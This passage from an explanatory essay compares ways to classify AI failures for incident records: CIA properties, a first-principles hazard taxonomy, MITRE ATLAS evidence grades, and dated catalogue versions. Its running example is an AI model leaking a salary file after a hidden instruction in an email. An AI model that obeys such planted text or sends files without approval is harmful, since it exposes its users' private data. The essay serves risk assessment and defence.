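Classifying failures by whether they violate confidentiality, integrity or availability helps to record losses but is little help in preventing them. A stolen laptop, a hidden instruction in an email and a badly configured database can all violate confidentiality, but each needs a different defence. Howard and Longstaff made the same objection to classifying attacks only by their results, which they said provides "limited information or insight". The three properties also leave out many failures that involve no attacker. For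 example, a company's staff may gradually forget how to do the accounts without the company losing any data or suffering any interruption.

Developers could add other properties, such as fairness or human control. But people disagree more about whether a system has respected human control than about whether a stranger has read a file. The hazard categories for influence and fairness were unstable for a similar reason, so adding these properties would probably make the classification somewhat less durable.

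### Deriving categories from first principles

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) argues that lists of familiar risks lead assessors to overlook unfamiliar ones. It adapts a method from nuclear power and aerospace, in which engineers trace how failures could combine into an accident. Engineers can calculate a power grid's risk from how often its generators, lines and transformers fail. A neural network doesn't divide into parts like this, and its behaviour can change after further training, so the adapted method starts from general aspects of an AI system and its surroundings.

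PRA for AI's *A Taxonomy for More Comprehensive AI Hazard Identification* presents the resulting taxonomy, which has four top-level categories: the system's capabilities, its specialist knowledge, the ways it can interact with its environment, and the areas of life where harm occurs. Assessors trace paths from the first three categories to the fourth. For the salary file, a path might run from the use of tools, through weak access control, to a loss of privacy. Nothing on this path depends on email or hidden text, so an assessor could have traced it before anyone had demonstrated the attack.

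The taxonomy has five levels, but the page includes only the top three. Examples of the two most concrete levels, which a tester would need most, are to follow. An assessor can still work out specific hazards from the upper levels, but two assessors may identify different ones, and less experienced people may not find many.

A taxonomy derived from first principles is also shaped by its period. The categories for tool use and autonomy reflect what people in 2025 expected AI systems to do. Microsoft's first taxonomy of agent failures also began with general abilities, but the failures it listed as unique to agents weren't among those Microsoft named as most common a year later. Deriving categories from first principles is a good way to find possible failures that nobody has reported, but it can't show which of them deserve attention first.

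### Evidence grades and dated versions

MITRE ATLAS assigns attacks maturity levels based on evidence, so it can include speculative attacks without presenting them as established. But these levels don't identify attacks that have stopped working. Adding the date of each attack's last known success would help, because readers would treat an attack that last worked in 2024 differently from one that worked last month.

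Keeping such dates current would take a lot of work. ATLAS had 140 techniques and sub-techniques in November 2025. Testing each one against three current systems every quarter would take 1,680 tests a year, and many would need several attempts. Relying on reported incidents would take less work, but an old date might then mean only that victims had stopped reporting the attack. Grades also favour attacks that leave clear evidence over slow harms such as the loss of skills.

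Dated versions and crosswalks make categories easier to replace, though they don't make any category last longer. They probably offer the most benefit for the effort of any of the proposals, because most of the revisions in AI taxonomies have been splits, mergers and changes of definition, which a crosswalk can record. Maintainers have to publish a mapping with each edition. They also have to avoid giving old identifiers new meanings, unlike Cisco, which reassigned the code it had used for jailbreaks. Users have to record which version they applied. A label of "Prompt Injection" without a date could refer to any of OWASP's three editions, and the 2026 definition covers cases that the 2023 one didn't.

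A company can combine the designs by using each for a different part of an incident record. It could record the salary theft as a privacy violation and a loss of confidentiality, note that the assistant could send files without approval, and add the name of the technique with the version of the catalogue it came from. If the technique were renamed in 2028, the company would have to translate only that part of the record. Developers could still use the technique and the missing approval to decide what to test and fix, which they couldn't do with the broader labels.

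This makes reporting slower, and people in a hurry may guess or leave fields blank. They also may not know the answers. The first report of such a theft would probably establish what leaked, but identifying the technique used could take weeks. A record therefore needs to let people mark a field as unknown and fill it in later. Otherwise, the technical categories will look rare because nobody had finished investigating when the form was due.
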